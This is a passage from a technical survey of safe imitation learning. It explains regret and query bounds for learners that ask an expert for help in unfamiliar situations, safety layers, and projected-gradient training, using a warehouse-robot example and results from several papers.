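where $D$ is the largest distance between any two inputs. The random queries account for the first term, since $pT = \sqrt{T/\varepsilon}$. The other two terms cover the familiarity check. Sometimes the proposed action is wrong when the check calls the expert, and the limit on mistakes also limits these queries. When the proposed action is right, the new input must be more than $\varepsilon^{1/n}$ from every earlier query of this kind with the same answer. Only so many points can fit into a limited space while keeping that distance from one another, and in $n$ dimensions the number is of order $D^n/\varepsilon$.

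In the proof, the assumption that the expert's policy is in the set serves only to limit the number of mistakes. If the best candidate disagreed with the operator on 1 per cent of a million decisions, the robot could make about 10,000 extra mistakes. If each one added 0.0001 to the regret, together they would add 1, and the guarantee would fail even though no single decision was very dangerous.

### What the bounds amount to

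Plaut and colleagues choose $\varepsilon = T^{-2n/(2n+1)}$. The regret is then of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$, and the number of queries is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ if we leave out the logarithm and the terms for complexity and distance. As $T$ grows, the regret and the share of steps with a query both go to zero.

The table shows results for a million steps, which would take the robot about eleven and a half days at one decision a second. It sets $L$ and all constants to 1 and leaves out logarithms.

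| Numbers per input ($n$) | Mistakes | Extra risk per mistake | Regret | Steps with a query (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 25 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 53 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 72 |

With one number per input, the operator answers about 100,000 questions, and the robot's extra risk over the whole run is around 1 per cent. With ten numbers, she answers about 720,000 questions, and the bound still allows an extra risk of 52 per cent. The warehouse robot, with five numbers per input, falls in between. It would ask for help on more than half of its steps, and few designers would accept the resulting guarantee.

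Inputs with more numbers are harder because the record has to cover a space that grows exponentially with $n$. To keep the number of queries manageable, the learner must accept answers from more distant inputs. In a space one unit wide, it borrows answers only from within 0.0001 of the current input at $n = 1$, but from as far as 0.27 at $n = 10$. With ten numbers per input, reducing the query rate to 10 per cent and the regret to 0.01 would take a horizon of $10^{42}$ steps, and a camera image has thousands of numbers. Plaut and colleagues note that exponential dependence on the dimension is typical of online learning that relies on distances.

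The 100,000 queries at $n = 1$ are exactly the expected number of random queries, and the familiarity check adds more. The omitted constants make the regret larger than in the table. For a VC dimension of 1 and uniformly distributed inputs, the paper's proof gives at most about 1,400 mistakes instead of 100, and a regret of 0.14 instead of 0.01. So if the operator never falls, the robot survives a million steps with a probability of at least 86 per cent. That is far from safe, but the bound is meaningful, unlike the Bayesian imitator's bounds on rare events.

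A longer run has a lower total risk because the designers choose $\varepsilon$ to suit the horizon, and a robot built for a longer run is more careful at each step. A given robot doesn't become safer simply by running for longer. For a billion steps with $n = 1$, the regret in the table's terms falls to 0.001 and the query rate to about 3 per cent, but the robot asks 32 million questions.

Designers can also choose $\varepsilon$ to suit the stakes. With a million steps and $n = 1$, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.0001 to 0.00001 lowers the regret by a factor of 100, to 0.0001, but raises the random queries from 10 to 32 per cent of steps. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 reduces the queries to about 3 per cent, but the regret becomes 1, so there is no useful guarantee. At $\varepsilon = 0.000001$, the learner asks at every step.

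The range of usable values of $\varepsilon$ narrows as the dimension $n$ grows. The regret, as expressed in the table, is below 1 only if $\varepsilon$ is below $T^{-n/(n+1)}$, and the learner asks for help on every step unless $\varepsilon$ is above $1/T$. For a million steps, the usable values span a factor of 1,000 when $n = 1$ but only 3.5 when $n = 10$.

Running time is another obstacle, because it grows with the horizon times the number of candidates. In the smoothed case, there can be as many as $(41/\varepsilon)^d$ candidates. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this is 410,000 for $d = 1$ and about $10^{28}$ for $d = 5$. A practical version would have to replace Hedge with something that doesn't list every candidate, such as a neural network, and would need a new proof.

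Even a feasible version would need an expert available for all these questions. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that has no expert and can only decline to act.

### A better guarantee in one dimension

For inputs that are a single number, the paper has another algorithm that doesn't use Hedge. The learner divides the range of inputs into short intervals. It asks for help the first time an input falls in an interval, and repeats the answer for later inputs in that interval. Once it has used an interval a certain number of times, it splits the interval in half and asks again in any half that doesn't contain an earlier query.

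The splitting matters because the expert may switch actions inside an interval. An opponent could then keep choosing inputs on the side where the recorded answer is wrong. Each wrong action would do little harm, but without further questions there could be a million of them. Splitting the interval halves the harm from each later mistake.

Suppose the expert's policy divides the range into at most $K$ stretches with one action each. If the initial intervals have length $1/g$ and the learner splits an interval after $T/g$ uses, then for any sequence of inputs

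$$\text{additive regret} \le \frac{2LKT}{g^2}, \qquad \text{queries} \le (D + 4)\,g.$$

For the operator's turning rule, $K = 2$. With a million steps, $L = 1$, $D = 1$ and $g = 10{,}000$, the regret is at most 0.04, and the robot asks at most 50,000 questions, or 5 per cent of steps. These bounds include all the constants and hold even if an opponent picks every input. They improve on the Hedge version's 14 per cent risk and 10 per cent query rate.

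Plaut and colleagues present this algorithm mainly to show that a learner can avoid catastrophe with some sets of policies that are not learnable in ordinary online learning against an arbitrary opponent. The algorithm would also be the better choice for a hazard that depends on only one measurement, but few hazards do, and the paper doesn't extend the algorithm to more dimensions.

### When similar situations need opposite actions

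Local generalization can fail without warning to the learner. Suppose the robot sees only through a camera, and identical yellow lines mark the edge of the platform and a walkway in the middle. The two images differ only by a thin shadow below the line at the edge. The operator drives straight across the walkway but turns back at the edge.

If the robot has asked about the walkway but not about the edge, it has a recorded answer of "straight on" for an image almost the same as the one it sees at the edge. When Hedge proposes going straight on at the edge, the familiarity check finds that answer and lets the robot drive over. The check fails because it only measures how similar the images are, not because of bad luck or lack of data.

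A large enough $L$ would technically satisfy the formula here. If the images are 0.001 apart and the wrong action is always fatal, $L$ has to be at least 1,000. The regret of 0.01 in the first row of the table then becomes 10, and the guarantee is worthless. The algorithm doesn't need to know $L$, which is convenient, but it also means the robot behaves the same way whether $L$ is 1 or 1,000.

Describing the situation differently to the robot may solve the problem. With a sensor that measures the depth of the floor ahead, the inputs for the edge and the walkway would be far apart, and the robot would ask for help. Plaut and colleagues point out that the algorithm only uses distances to past inputs, so a trained detector of unfamiliar inputs could supply them. Local generalization then has to hold for the distances the detector produces. A detector that ignores the shadow has the same flaw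 as the raw image, and the designers may not discover this until the robot falls.

The paper proves that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without local generalization, any learner whose query rate goes to zero has unbounded regret in the worst case. This is true even with uniformly random inputs and a set of policies with a VC dimension of 2, for which ordinary online learning is easy.

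The proof again divides the interval from 0 to 1 into sections. One action is right everywhere except in a single section, chosen at random, where the other action is right. Any wrong action is immediately fatal. With a million steps, 10,000 queries and 100,000 sections, the learner has at most about a 10 per cent chance of asking for help in that section. About ten inputs fall there, and the chance that none does is roughly one in 20,000. If the learner hasn't found the section, it either takes the usual action there and fails, or tries the other action somewhere and almost certainly picks the wrong place. Its overall chance of a fatal mistake is about 90 per cent, which approaches 100 per cent as the query rate falls.

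An ordinary online learner would do well on this problem by always taking the usual action, which is right on about 99,999 of every 100,000 steps. Simple policies and random inputs keep the number of mistakes low, but a mistake can still cause harm.

The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't test how often real tasks satisfy local generalization. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) provides some early evidence about asking for help in unfamiliar situations. It used learners trained by reinforcement learning in the video game CoinRun, where a learner can pick up a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. The experiments compared several rules for deciding when to ask a supervisor, and asking consistently improved performance. These results support asking when a situation looks unfamiliar, but they don't test the bounds on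 catastrophe, because a failed run in a game does no lasting harm.

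## Earning reward where mistakes cannot be undone

If a robot's only goal is to stay on the platform, it can score perfectly by parking in the middle and never moving again, but then it doesn't move any crates. In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, Plaut and colleagues add reward to their model. Their learner still asks for help in unfamiliar situations. They prove that over a long enough run it earns nearly as much reward as the expert, and that the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks towards zero.

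Two results from 2019 cover environments with finitely many states. One lets the learner do better than its expert, and the other replaces the expert with trial runs that the learner requests.

### Environments with points of no return

The standard model of such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a transition function $P(s,a)$, which gives the probability of each possible next state after action $a$ in state $s$. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so if worn brakes affect where the robot stops, the state has to include the wear.

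*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes communicating MDPs, where the learner can get from any state to any other, from unichain and multichain ones. Unichain and multichain MDPs differ in their number of recurrent classes, which are groups of states that a policy keeps revisiting and never leaves. A unichain MDP has one such class, so the robot may leave some states for good but always ends up in the same region. A multichain MDP can have several. Under a careful policy, the positions on the platform form one class, and the floor below forms another because a fallen robot stays there.

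An action can be irreversible without looking like an accident. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object out of its reach. The arm still works, but it can't return to the states with high reward.

Some irreversible steps are desirable. For example, the operator might send the robot down a one-way ramp to a floor with more work. *When to Ask for Help* assumes that the best policy stays in the part of the environment that contains the starting states. Plaut and colleagues don't assume this, so in their setting a robot that refused every irreversible step could earn far less than the operator.

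### From constant feedback to occasional questions

Plaut and colleagues build their learner from an ordinary prediction algorithm through a series of reductions. A reduction turns any algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for a harder one, and bounds the resulting loss in performance.

They start with a predictor that guesses the expert's action at every step and then finds out what it was. The operator would have to label every decision. The first reduction asks her at random instead, with probability $k/T$ at each step, and shows the predictor only the steps on which she answered. If the predictor makes at most $R(k)$ mistakes over $k$ labelled steps, it makes on average at most

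$$\frac{T}{k}\,R(k)$$

mistakes over all $T$ steps. The labelled steps are a random sample, so each mistake among them stands for about $T/k$ mistakes in the whole run.

If the expert's policy belongs to a set with Littlestone dimension $d$, a suitable predictor makes at most $d$ mistakes, however many labels it gets. With a million steps, about 32,000 questions and $d = 1$, the reduction limits mistakes to 32. For a set of a million policies, $d$ can be about 20, which raises the limit to about 630.

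These low numbers depend on realizability. Without it, typical bounds grow like $\sqrt{k}$, and with the same 32,000 questions such a bound would allow about 5,600 mistakes. Plaut and colleagues found that these bounds are too weak for the rest of their proof.

The second reduction adds the familiarity check from their work on survival. If $\rho$ is the greatest distance over which the learner may borrow an earlier answer, and the predictor makes at most $M$ mistakes, the total extra risk is at most $L\rho M$, by the same argument as before. The number of queries is of order

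$$k + M + \frac{|A|\,D^n}{\rho^n},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $D$ the largest distance between two states and $n$ how many numbers describe a state.

For $n = 1$ and a million steps, Plaut and colleagues' choice of $\rho$ is 0.001. With $L = 1$ and 32 mistakes, the extra risk is at most 0.032. If we again set all constants to 1, their earlier algorithm limited the extra risk to 0.01 but needed 100,000 random questions. The new version therefore has a weaker guarantee but asks only about a third as many questions.

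In the smoothed case, the predictor also learns faster from each answer. One wrong prediction cuts a candidate policy's weight by 63 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent before. The predictor can make this larger cut because its list of candidates is fine enough for one of them to match the expert almost everywhere. But the list can be very long. For a million steps, it can reach 41 million policies with a VC dimension of 1, and about $10^{38}$ with a dimension of 5.

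### Splitting regret into states and actions

The last reduction changes nothing in the algorithm. It shows that a learner with a good enough guarantee for survival must also earn reward. Regret here compares separate runs, with $s_t^E$ for the expert's states and $s_t$ for the learner's. Plaut and colleagues add and subtract what the expert's actions would have earned in the learner's states, which splits the regret in two:

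$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(s_t^E,\pi_E(s_t^E)\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(s_t,\pi_E(s_t)\big)\Big]}_{\text{state-based}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(s_t,\pi_E(s_t)\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]}_{\text{action-based}}.$$

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for each of 10,000 steps on the platform, but drives over the edge on the first step. If that step still earns its reward, the action-based regret is 0, because the operator's actions would also earn nothing at the bottom of the drop. The state-based regret is 9,999, because she would have stayed on the platform for all 10,000 steps. Some definitions of regret leave out the loss from a fall because they count only the action-based part.

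To bound the state-based part, let $\Delta_t$ be the largest difference, over all sets of states, between the expert's chance of being in the set at step $t$ and the learner's. Both start from the same distribution of states, so $\Delta_1 = 0$. The gap can grow only if the learner's action gives different probabilities for the next state than the expert's would, because following the same policy from two different distributions never increases the difference between them. Suppose that, from the learner's current states, the expert's action would reach some set with probability 0.501 and the learner's reaches it with probability 0.500. If no other set has a larger difference, $\Delta_t$ rises by at most 0.001.

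So $\Delta_t$ is at most the sum of these one-step differences.

### Why a general guarantee yields reward

The guarantee for survival applies to these differences because of how Plaut and colleagues define a payoff. It was the chance of avoiding catastrophe at one step, but the theorem only requires a number between 0 and 1 that satisfies local generalization. They therefore pick, for each step $i$, the set of states $X_i$ with the largest one-step difference, and use

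$$\mu_i(s,a) = \text{the probability that action } a \text{ in state } s \text{ leads into } X_i$$

as the payoff.

The learner never observes payoffs, so it behaves the same whichever payoffs the proof uses, and one run satisfies the bound for all of them. If $R$ is the bound on additive regret in the survival model, the one-step differences add up to at most $R$, so $\Delta_t \le R$ at every step. Each step earns at most 1, so the state-based regret is at most $TR$. Using the reward itself as the payoff limits the action-based regret to $R$, so the total regret is at most $(T+1)R$.

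The parked robot is safe on this platform, but it doesn't satisfy the general guarantee. If the payoff is the chance of not falling, the robot has no regret. But the guarantee has to hold for every permitted payoff, including the chance that the robot's next position is outside its parking space. The operator would drive off, so under this payoff she gets 1 and the robot gets 0 at every step, and the regret grows to $T$.

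The bound on $\Delta_t$ also improves the safety guarantee. Unlike regret in the survival model, it compares separate runs, so it includes the risk of reaching a wet patch where even the operator might fall. A fallen robot stays down, so its chance of being at the bottom at the end of the run equals the chance that it fell during the run. This chance can exceed the operator's by at most $R$. In the example with 32 mistakes, $R$ is 0.032, so a robot whose operator never falls has at most a 3.2 per cent chance of falling in a million steps. With a million candidate policies, the limit is about 63 per cent.

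The guarantee is additive, though. If the operator's chance of an accident is one in a billion, a bound of 3.2 per cent allows the robot's chance to be millions of times higher.

### The rates, and what they cost in higher dimensions

Plaut and colleagues' final theorem needs the same limits on the complexity of the expert's policy as their result on survival. With $d$ for the Littlestone or VC dimension and $\sigma$ for the degree of smoothing, it gives

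$$\text{regret} = O\Big(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\big(d\log T + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}\big)\Big), \qquad \text{queries} = O\Big(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\big(d + \tfrac{1}{\sigma} + \mathbb{E}[D^n]\big)\Big).$$

In the Littlestone case, the terms with $\sigma$ disappear, and the reward doesn't need to satisfy local generalization. The proof counts each mistake as losing the full reward of one step, which adds very little to the total.

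If we set the constants and $L$ to 1 and leave out the other factors, regret per step and the share of steps with a query both equal $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$.

| Numbers per state ($n$) | Reward lost and steps with a query, over a million steps (per cent each) | Steps needed to reduce both to 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 10 | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 32 | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 53 | $10^{44}$ |

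Each number added to the state makes the necessary run 10,000 times longer. At one decision per second, $10^8$ steps take about three years. The warehouse robot, whose state has five numbers, would need about two million times the age of the universe.

Most of this comes from the number of questions it takes to cover an $n$-dimensional space. Irreversibility doesn't seem to make it worse. Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko, for environments where the learner can always recover, has the same exponent in its regret bound. They expect that recorded demonstrations at the start could improve the rates a lot, since the learner wouldn't have to cover the whole space with questions. Recordings would help the robot most where the operator usually drives.

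They describe the algorithm as not ready for practical use. It also needs a full view of the state and a perfect measure of the distance between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

### A stronger form of local generalization

The extension to reward relies on a more demanding assumption than survival did. Local generalization now has to hold for the entire distribution of next states:

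$$\big\|P(s,\pi_E(s)) - P(s,\pi_E(s'))\big\|_{TV} \le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

The left side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of states.

The operator's rule of turning inwards within a metre of the edge caused no problem for survival, because turning and driving straight are both safe at about one metre. But the two actions take the robot to different places. If the robot moves exactly as commanded, the two next positions never coincide, so the left side is 1 even when $s$ and $s'$ are only a millimetre apart, on opposite sides of the one-metre line. $L$ would then have to be at least 1,000 per metre, and it would have to grow without limit as the positions got closer. Random variation in the robot's movement reduces the left side, but not to zero, so there is still no finite $L$ that is large enough.

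The assumption can hold if the states have gaps between them. Rounding the robot's position to the nearest ten centimetres allows $L = 10$ per metre. But the platform then has finitely many positions, and the robot could eventually ask about each one. A better encoding would leave gaps only where the operator changes her action, but the designers would need to know where that happens. Plaut and colleagues suggest a less strict version of local generalization as future work.

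### Learning to do better than a safe expert

Plaut and colleagues' learner ignores any reward it receives and aims only to match the expert. If the operator is careful but slow, the robot will be slow too. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) describes a learner that uses a safe expert to avoid traps and then outperforms that expert. A trap is a state that permanently lowers the reward the learner can earn. Kosoy notes that algorithms which rely on episodes to guarantee low regret in general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

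The designers start with a list of $N$ hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each contains a complete description of how the environment works and how the expert behaves. The reward of each state is known. In every hypothesis, the expert must never choose an action that leads into a trap, and must choose an optimal action with a probability above some $\varepsilon$. The learner then works in intervals:

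1. At the start of an interval, it draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to the hypotheses' current probabilities, and finds the best policy for it.
2. At each step, it checks the action this policy recommends. If every remaining hypothesis gives the expert some chance of choosing that action, the action is safe, and the learner takes it.
3. If any remaining hypothesis rules the action out for the expert, the learner lets her act instead.
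4. It updates the probabilities after every step and discards hypotheses that fall below a threshold $\eta$. If it discards the one it drew, it takes only actions it knows to be safe until the interval ends, and asks the expert when there are none.

Suppose the robot can take a short aisle or a long one, and it considers two hypotheses equally likely. In the first, the short aisle is safe and the operator takes it a fifth of the time. In the second, the short aisle has a hole in the floor and she never takes it. When the robot draws the first hypothesis, it would take the short aisle but has to ask the operator. If she takes the short aisle even once, the second hypothesis is ruled out. The robot can then take the short aisle every time and earn more reward than she does.

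If the operator always takes the long aisle, the first hypothesis becomes less probable with each answer. With $\eta = 0.05$, the robot discards it after 14 answers. This could be a mistake, since an operator who takes the short aisle a fifth of the time has about a 4 per cent chance of avoiding it 14 times in a row. In that case the robot stays safe but never discovers the better route.

Each time the learner asks, it gains at least a certain amount of information about which hypothesis is true, and there is only so much to gain. Kosoy uses this to limit the number of questions. She measures performance with a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes rewards count less the later they come. It plays the part of a horizon of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so $\gamma = 0.999999$ corresponds to a million. On a scale from 0 to 1, and up to a constant, her learner falls short of the best possible policy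 by at most

$$\left(N^6 \ln N \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + |A|\right)(\bar{t}+1)\right)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

where $\bar{t}$ measures how much a recoverable error can cost. The number of questions grows only as the fourth root of the horizon.

The number of hypotheses has a large effect on this bound. With ten hypotheses, four actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar{t} = 3$, the bound for a million steps is about 3.4, which is useless because the quantity it bounds cannot exceed 1. The bound falls to about 0.1 at a horizon of $10^{12}$ steps. If the designers don't know which of 20 squares on the floor are traps, they need $2^{20}$ hypotheses, and the horizon has to exceed $10^{36}$ steps before the bound drops below 1.

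Plaut and colleagues describe the regret bounds in both 2019 papers as linear in the number of states, but Kosoy gives her bound in terms of the number of hypotheses and leaves one in terms of states to future work.

The assumption about the expert is strict. An operator with even a one-in-a-billion chance of steering over the edge doesn't qualify, however skilled she is. An expert who chooses at random does qualify if every action is safe, but a learner that always asked such an expert would never do better than chance. Plaut and colleagues' theorem covers the fallible operator, but guarantees only that the learner will come close to her record.

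### Asking for trial runs

Maillard and colleagues let the learner request rollouts, in which an external source runs a policy the learner specifies and reports what happened. The learner requests them only when it needs them, instead of exploring dangerous parts of the environment itself.

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* bounds what it calls active regret at order $\sqrt{T}$ for a large class of multichain MDPs. The rollouts take about $\log T$ steps in total. For a million steps, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $\log T$ is about 14, though the omitted constants may be large. Plaut and colleagues say that this regret bound also contains a parameter $\gamma^*$ that depends on the environment, while their own bound holds in the worst case for every environment that meets their assumptions.

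This method doesn't require anyone to know the right action, but something has to carry out the requested policy. If the robot requests the result of driving straight ahead at the edge, that result has to come from an accurate simulator or from a second robot that the company is willing to lose.

The table compares the three results. For Kosoy's, $T$ stands for $1/(1-\gamma)$.

| | Plaut and colleagues | Kosoy | Maillard and colleagues |
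|---|---|---|---|
| States | can be infinitely many | finitely many | finitely many |
| Source of help | an expert, who may be imperfect | an expert who never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | rollouts of policies the learner chooses |
| Growth of total regret | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Growth of help needed | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ | $T^{1/4}$ | $\log T$ |
| Experiments | none | none | small grid worlds |

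The two older results have better growth rates because they assume finitely many states, so a learner can eventually become familiar with all of them. Plaut and colleagues' learner has to judge states it has never seen.

Only Maillard and colleagues tested their algorithm. On a few illustrative grid worlds, it outperformed R-Max and UCRL, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both explore on the assumption that anything untried might be excellent, and they can't request rollouts, so they do particularly badly where there are traps. The other two papers contain only proofs and don't measure how often a real expert would have to answer or how many accidents would happen while the learner was still asking.

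## Safety limits and fallbacks when no expert can be asked

The Bayesian imitator and Plaut and colleagues' learners need an expert available for as long as they run, but a warehouse that operates at night may not have one. The Heaven or Hell problem still applies there, so designers have to give the learner some information about danger before it starts, such as a model of how the robot moves, the option of doing nothing, or a cautious policy that can take over. If that information is wrong, the robot may fall before anyone notices.

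### A layer that lets only safe actions through

Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, built an imitator that can carry out only actions it has checked. An action counts as safe if the learner would still have at least one plan afterwards that avoids every collision, whatever the other vehicles do within assumed limits. Let $d(s)$ be positive if state $s$ is a collision and zero or negative otherwise. The safety cost of action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ is

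$$w_t(s,a) = \min_{\text{learner's plans}}\;\max_{\text{others' behaviour}}\;\max_{t' > t}\, d(s_{t'}),$$

and the action is safe if this is at most zero.

Suppose the warehouse robot's only fallback is an emergency stop. If it moves at 1 metre a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs half a metre to stop. An action is safe if it leaves the robot moving at that speed 60 centimetres from the edge, but not if it leaves it 40 centimetres away.

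The learner can't check every steering angle and acceleration, so it divides the range of actions into boxes. One version checks the centre of each box and uses a limit on how fast $w_t$ can change with the action. If $w_t$ changes by at most 2 per unit of action and equals $-0.1$ at the centre, every action within 0.05 of the centre is safe. Over long horizons the limit may have to be much larger, and the same margin would then cover a far smaller box. For example, if a small difference between two states can grow by 10 per cent at each step, it can become 117 times larger in 50 steps. A second version checks only the corners of each box, which is enough when the dynamics are linear and $d$ is convex.

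The safety layer is the last stage of the policy. If the proposed action lies in a safe box, the layer leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the layer shifts and rescales the unsafe box, along with the action, onto the nearest safe box. Several boxes can map onto the same safe box, so the probability density of a final action is a sum over all the boxes that could have produced it. Geiger and Straehle derive an exact formula for this sum because they train their learner with GAIL, which needs the density to update the policy.

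The learner also stores the plan that made its last action safe. If no box is entirely safe at the next step, it follows the stored plan. So if the learner has a safe action at the first step, it has one at every later step up to the horizon. This holds during GAIL's many practice runs as well as in deployment.

### Why the layer should be there during training

Training an ordinary policy and adding the layer afterwards would take less computation and be just as safe, but Geiger and Straehle show that the resulting policy can be much worse at imitating the expert.

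First suppose the layer is present throughout. The total cost of a run is $T$ times the average cost per step, and that average depends only on how much of the run the learner spends in each state. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between the learner's time-averaged distribution of states and actions and the expert's. If a step costs at most $c_{\max}$, the average costs differ by at most $2\varepsilon c_{\max}$, so over the whole run

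$$|\text{learner's cost} - \text{expert's cost}| \le 2\varepsilon T c_{\max}.$$

The bound assumes that training made $\varepsilon$ small. This is possible in principle if the expert always acts safely, because the layer then changes only actions the expert never takes.

Now suppose the designers add the layer after training. In Geiger and Straehle's example, the expert follows another car at a constant distance. The learner does the same, but at each step it accelerates by mistake with probability $\delta$. Without the layer, it gets too close, brakes and returns to its place after three steps out of position. The layer prevents it from getting that close, so after the mistake its only safe action is to pull over onto the side strip. It was never there in training and never learned how to return, so it stays there for the rest of the run.

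The chance that the car has left its place by step $t$ is $1-(1-\delta)^t$, or about $\delta t$ when $\delta t$ is small. Summing this over a run of $T$ steps gives an expected loss of about $\delta T^2/2$ steps. With $\delta = 0.0001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the original learner spends about 0.3 steps out of place, and the learner with the added layer spends about 48. Doubling $T$ doubles the original learner's loss to 0.6 steps but nearly quadruples the loss with the added layer, to 187.

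Geiger and Straehle also prove that the loss grows at most quadratically with the horizon. Their upper bound is $4\varepsilon T^2 c_{\max}/\nu$, where $\nu$ is the share of time the expert spends in the state it visits least. If the expert visits that state once in a thousand steps, the factor $1/\nu$ multiplies the bound by a thousand.

The experiment used about 1,500 car trajectories that drones recorded over a German motorway. The learner replaced one driver, while the other cars followed their recorded paths. The table gives results for the more flexible of two policy types. The errors measure the distance between the learner's path and the real driver's over four seconds.

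| Method | Crashed or left the road (per cent) | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 11 | 0.44 | 1.22 |
| GAIL with a penalty for collisions | 11 | 0.53 | 1.50 |
| GAIL with the layer added afterwards | 0 | 0.59 | 1.72 |
| Layer present in training (centre check) | 0 | 0.57 | 1.68 |

The layer eliminated the crashes, but a collision penalty did not. With the simpler type of policy, crashes were more common with the penalty than without it, at 22 per cent against 13. But training with the layer gave an average error only 0.02 lower than adding it later, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that the quadratic loss matters on real roads. Both versions with the layer imitated the driver noticeably worse than plain GAIL.

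The test was easier than real traffic in some ways. The other cars couldn't react to the learner, and Geiger and Straehle removed cars behind it and starting positions that were already unsafe. The crash rates come from test runs, so they don't show how often the learner crashed during training. Finding the safe actions took about 1.5 seconds per decision on an ordinary processor, and a car on a motorway would travel tens of metres in that time. The researchers expect to make this much faster.

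Designers have to know the dynamics and set limits on what everyone else can do. If the warehouse floor is wet and the robot can brake at only half the assumed rate, it needs a full metre to stop. The layer will still approve an approach that leaves 60 centimetres, and the robot will go over the edge because the stored plan is the same emergency stop. Designers could assume worse brakes, but if they assume the worst about everything, no action passes the check and the robot can't move. Geiger and Straehle note that human drivers often handle this trade-off surprisingly well, while worst-case reasoning tends to be too cautious.

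### Teaching a network to stay within the limits

A safety layer must run at every decision and can repeatedly change the learner's chosen action. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) use the safety check only during training and deploy the neural network without it.

For each training state, their analysis assumes a convex set of safe actions. Projecting an action means moving it to the nearest point in that set. Training then repeats three operations:

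1. One gradient step brings the network's actions closer to the expert's.
2. The computer projects the network's current action in each training state onto the safe set.
3. A series of safety steps moves the network's actions towards these projections. In the better version, the computer recalculates the projections before every safety step.

The number of safety steps grows with the logarithm of the number of iterations, so training becomes stricter as it goes on.

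The usual alternative is to add a penalty for unsafe actions to the imitation loss. Suppose the expert steers 8 degrees in some state, but anything above 5 is unsafe. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the network looks for the angle $v$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v-8)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(v-5)^2 \quad (v > 5), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad v = \frac{8+5\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

This is 5.27 degrees for $\lambda = 10$ and 5.03 for $\lambda = 100$. No finite weight brings it down to 5, and a large weight forces the network to learn in smaller steps.

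Suppose that, with interleaving, the imitation step moves the angle halfway from the limit of 5 to 8, and each safety step halves the excess over 5. The angle rises to 6.5, then falls to 5.19 after three safety steps and 5.0015 after ten. Designers can bring the angle as close to the limit as they want by adding safety steps, without changing the imitation step.

In a real network, all the states share the same parameters, so a correction in one state also changes the actions in others. The theorem measures this interference by a number $\kappa_S$, roughly the part of a safety step that goes in the wrong direction divided by the part that goes in the right one. A similar number $\kappa$ describes the imitation steps. If both stay below 1 and the number of safety steps keeps growing, then, under some technical conditions, the network's actions in the training states approach the safe set.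 If $\kappa + \kappa_S < 1$ as well, their eventual distance from the best safe actions is at most

$$\frac{\kappa+\kappa_S}{1-\kappa-\kappa_S}\,d_*,$$

where $d_*$ is the distance of the expert's own actions from the safe set. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\kappa_S = 0.2$, this is about $0.43\,d_*$. If the expert's actions are all safe, $d_*$ is zero and the network converges to them.

The theorem covers only the training states, so it doesn't protect against covariate shift.

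### The racing test

Cao and Borrelli tested the method on a simulated racing car. A planning program served as the expert and labelled states for DAgger over 300 rounds of training. An episode counted as a violation if the car left the track or turned more than 90 degrees away from the correct direction. The researchers ran the finished networks without a safety filter.

| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Lap time (seconds) |
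|---|---|---|
| Expert program | 31 of 120 (25.8%) | 5.171 |
| Expert program with a safety filter | none | 5.219 |
| Plain cloning | 55 of 360 (15.3%) | 5.144 |
| Cloning the filtered expert | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 |
| Penalty, at its best weight | 21 of 360 (5.8%) | 5.136 |
| Interleaving, projections fixed | 44 of 720 (6.1%) | 5.142 |
| Interleaving, projections recalculated | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 |

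Interleaving reduced violations from 15.3 to 1.0 per cent, with nearly the same lap time as plain cloning. Four of the six networks trained this way had no violations, and the other two had five and two. Even though the filtered expert was safe, the network that cloned it still violated the limits in 6.7 per cent of episodes.

The proof's conditions did not hold in the test, so it doesn't explain this success. The safety filter corrected only 6 to 7.5 per cent of the states it examined, and 88 to 95 per cent of the squared change from the safety steps fell on states that needed no correction. This puts $\kappa_S$ at about 0.94 or higher, too high for the bound on the distance from the best safe actions to apply. The set of safe actions wasn't convex either, and the filter searched it approximately by trying 57 candidates.

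The method works better when most states need correcting. In a simpler control problem, about 70 per cent of the training states needed correcting, and interleaving kept violations at 1 per cent or below. When Cao and Borrelli changed the problem so that only 1.5 per cent of states did, additional safety steps stopped helping.

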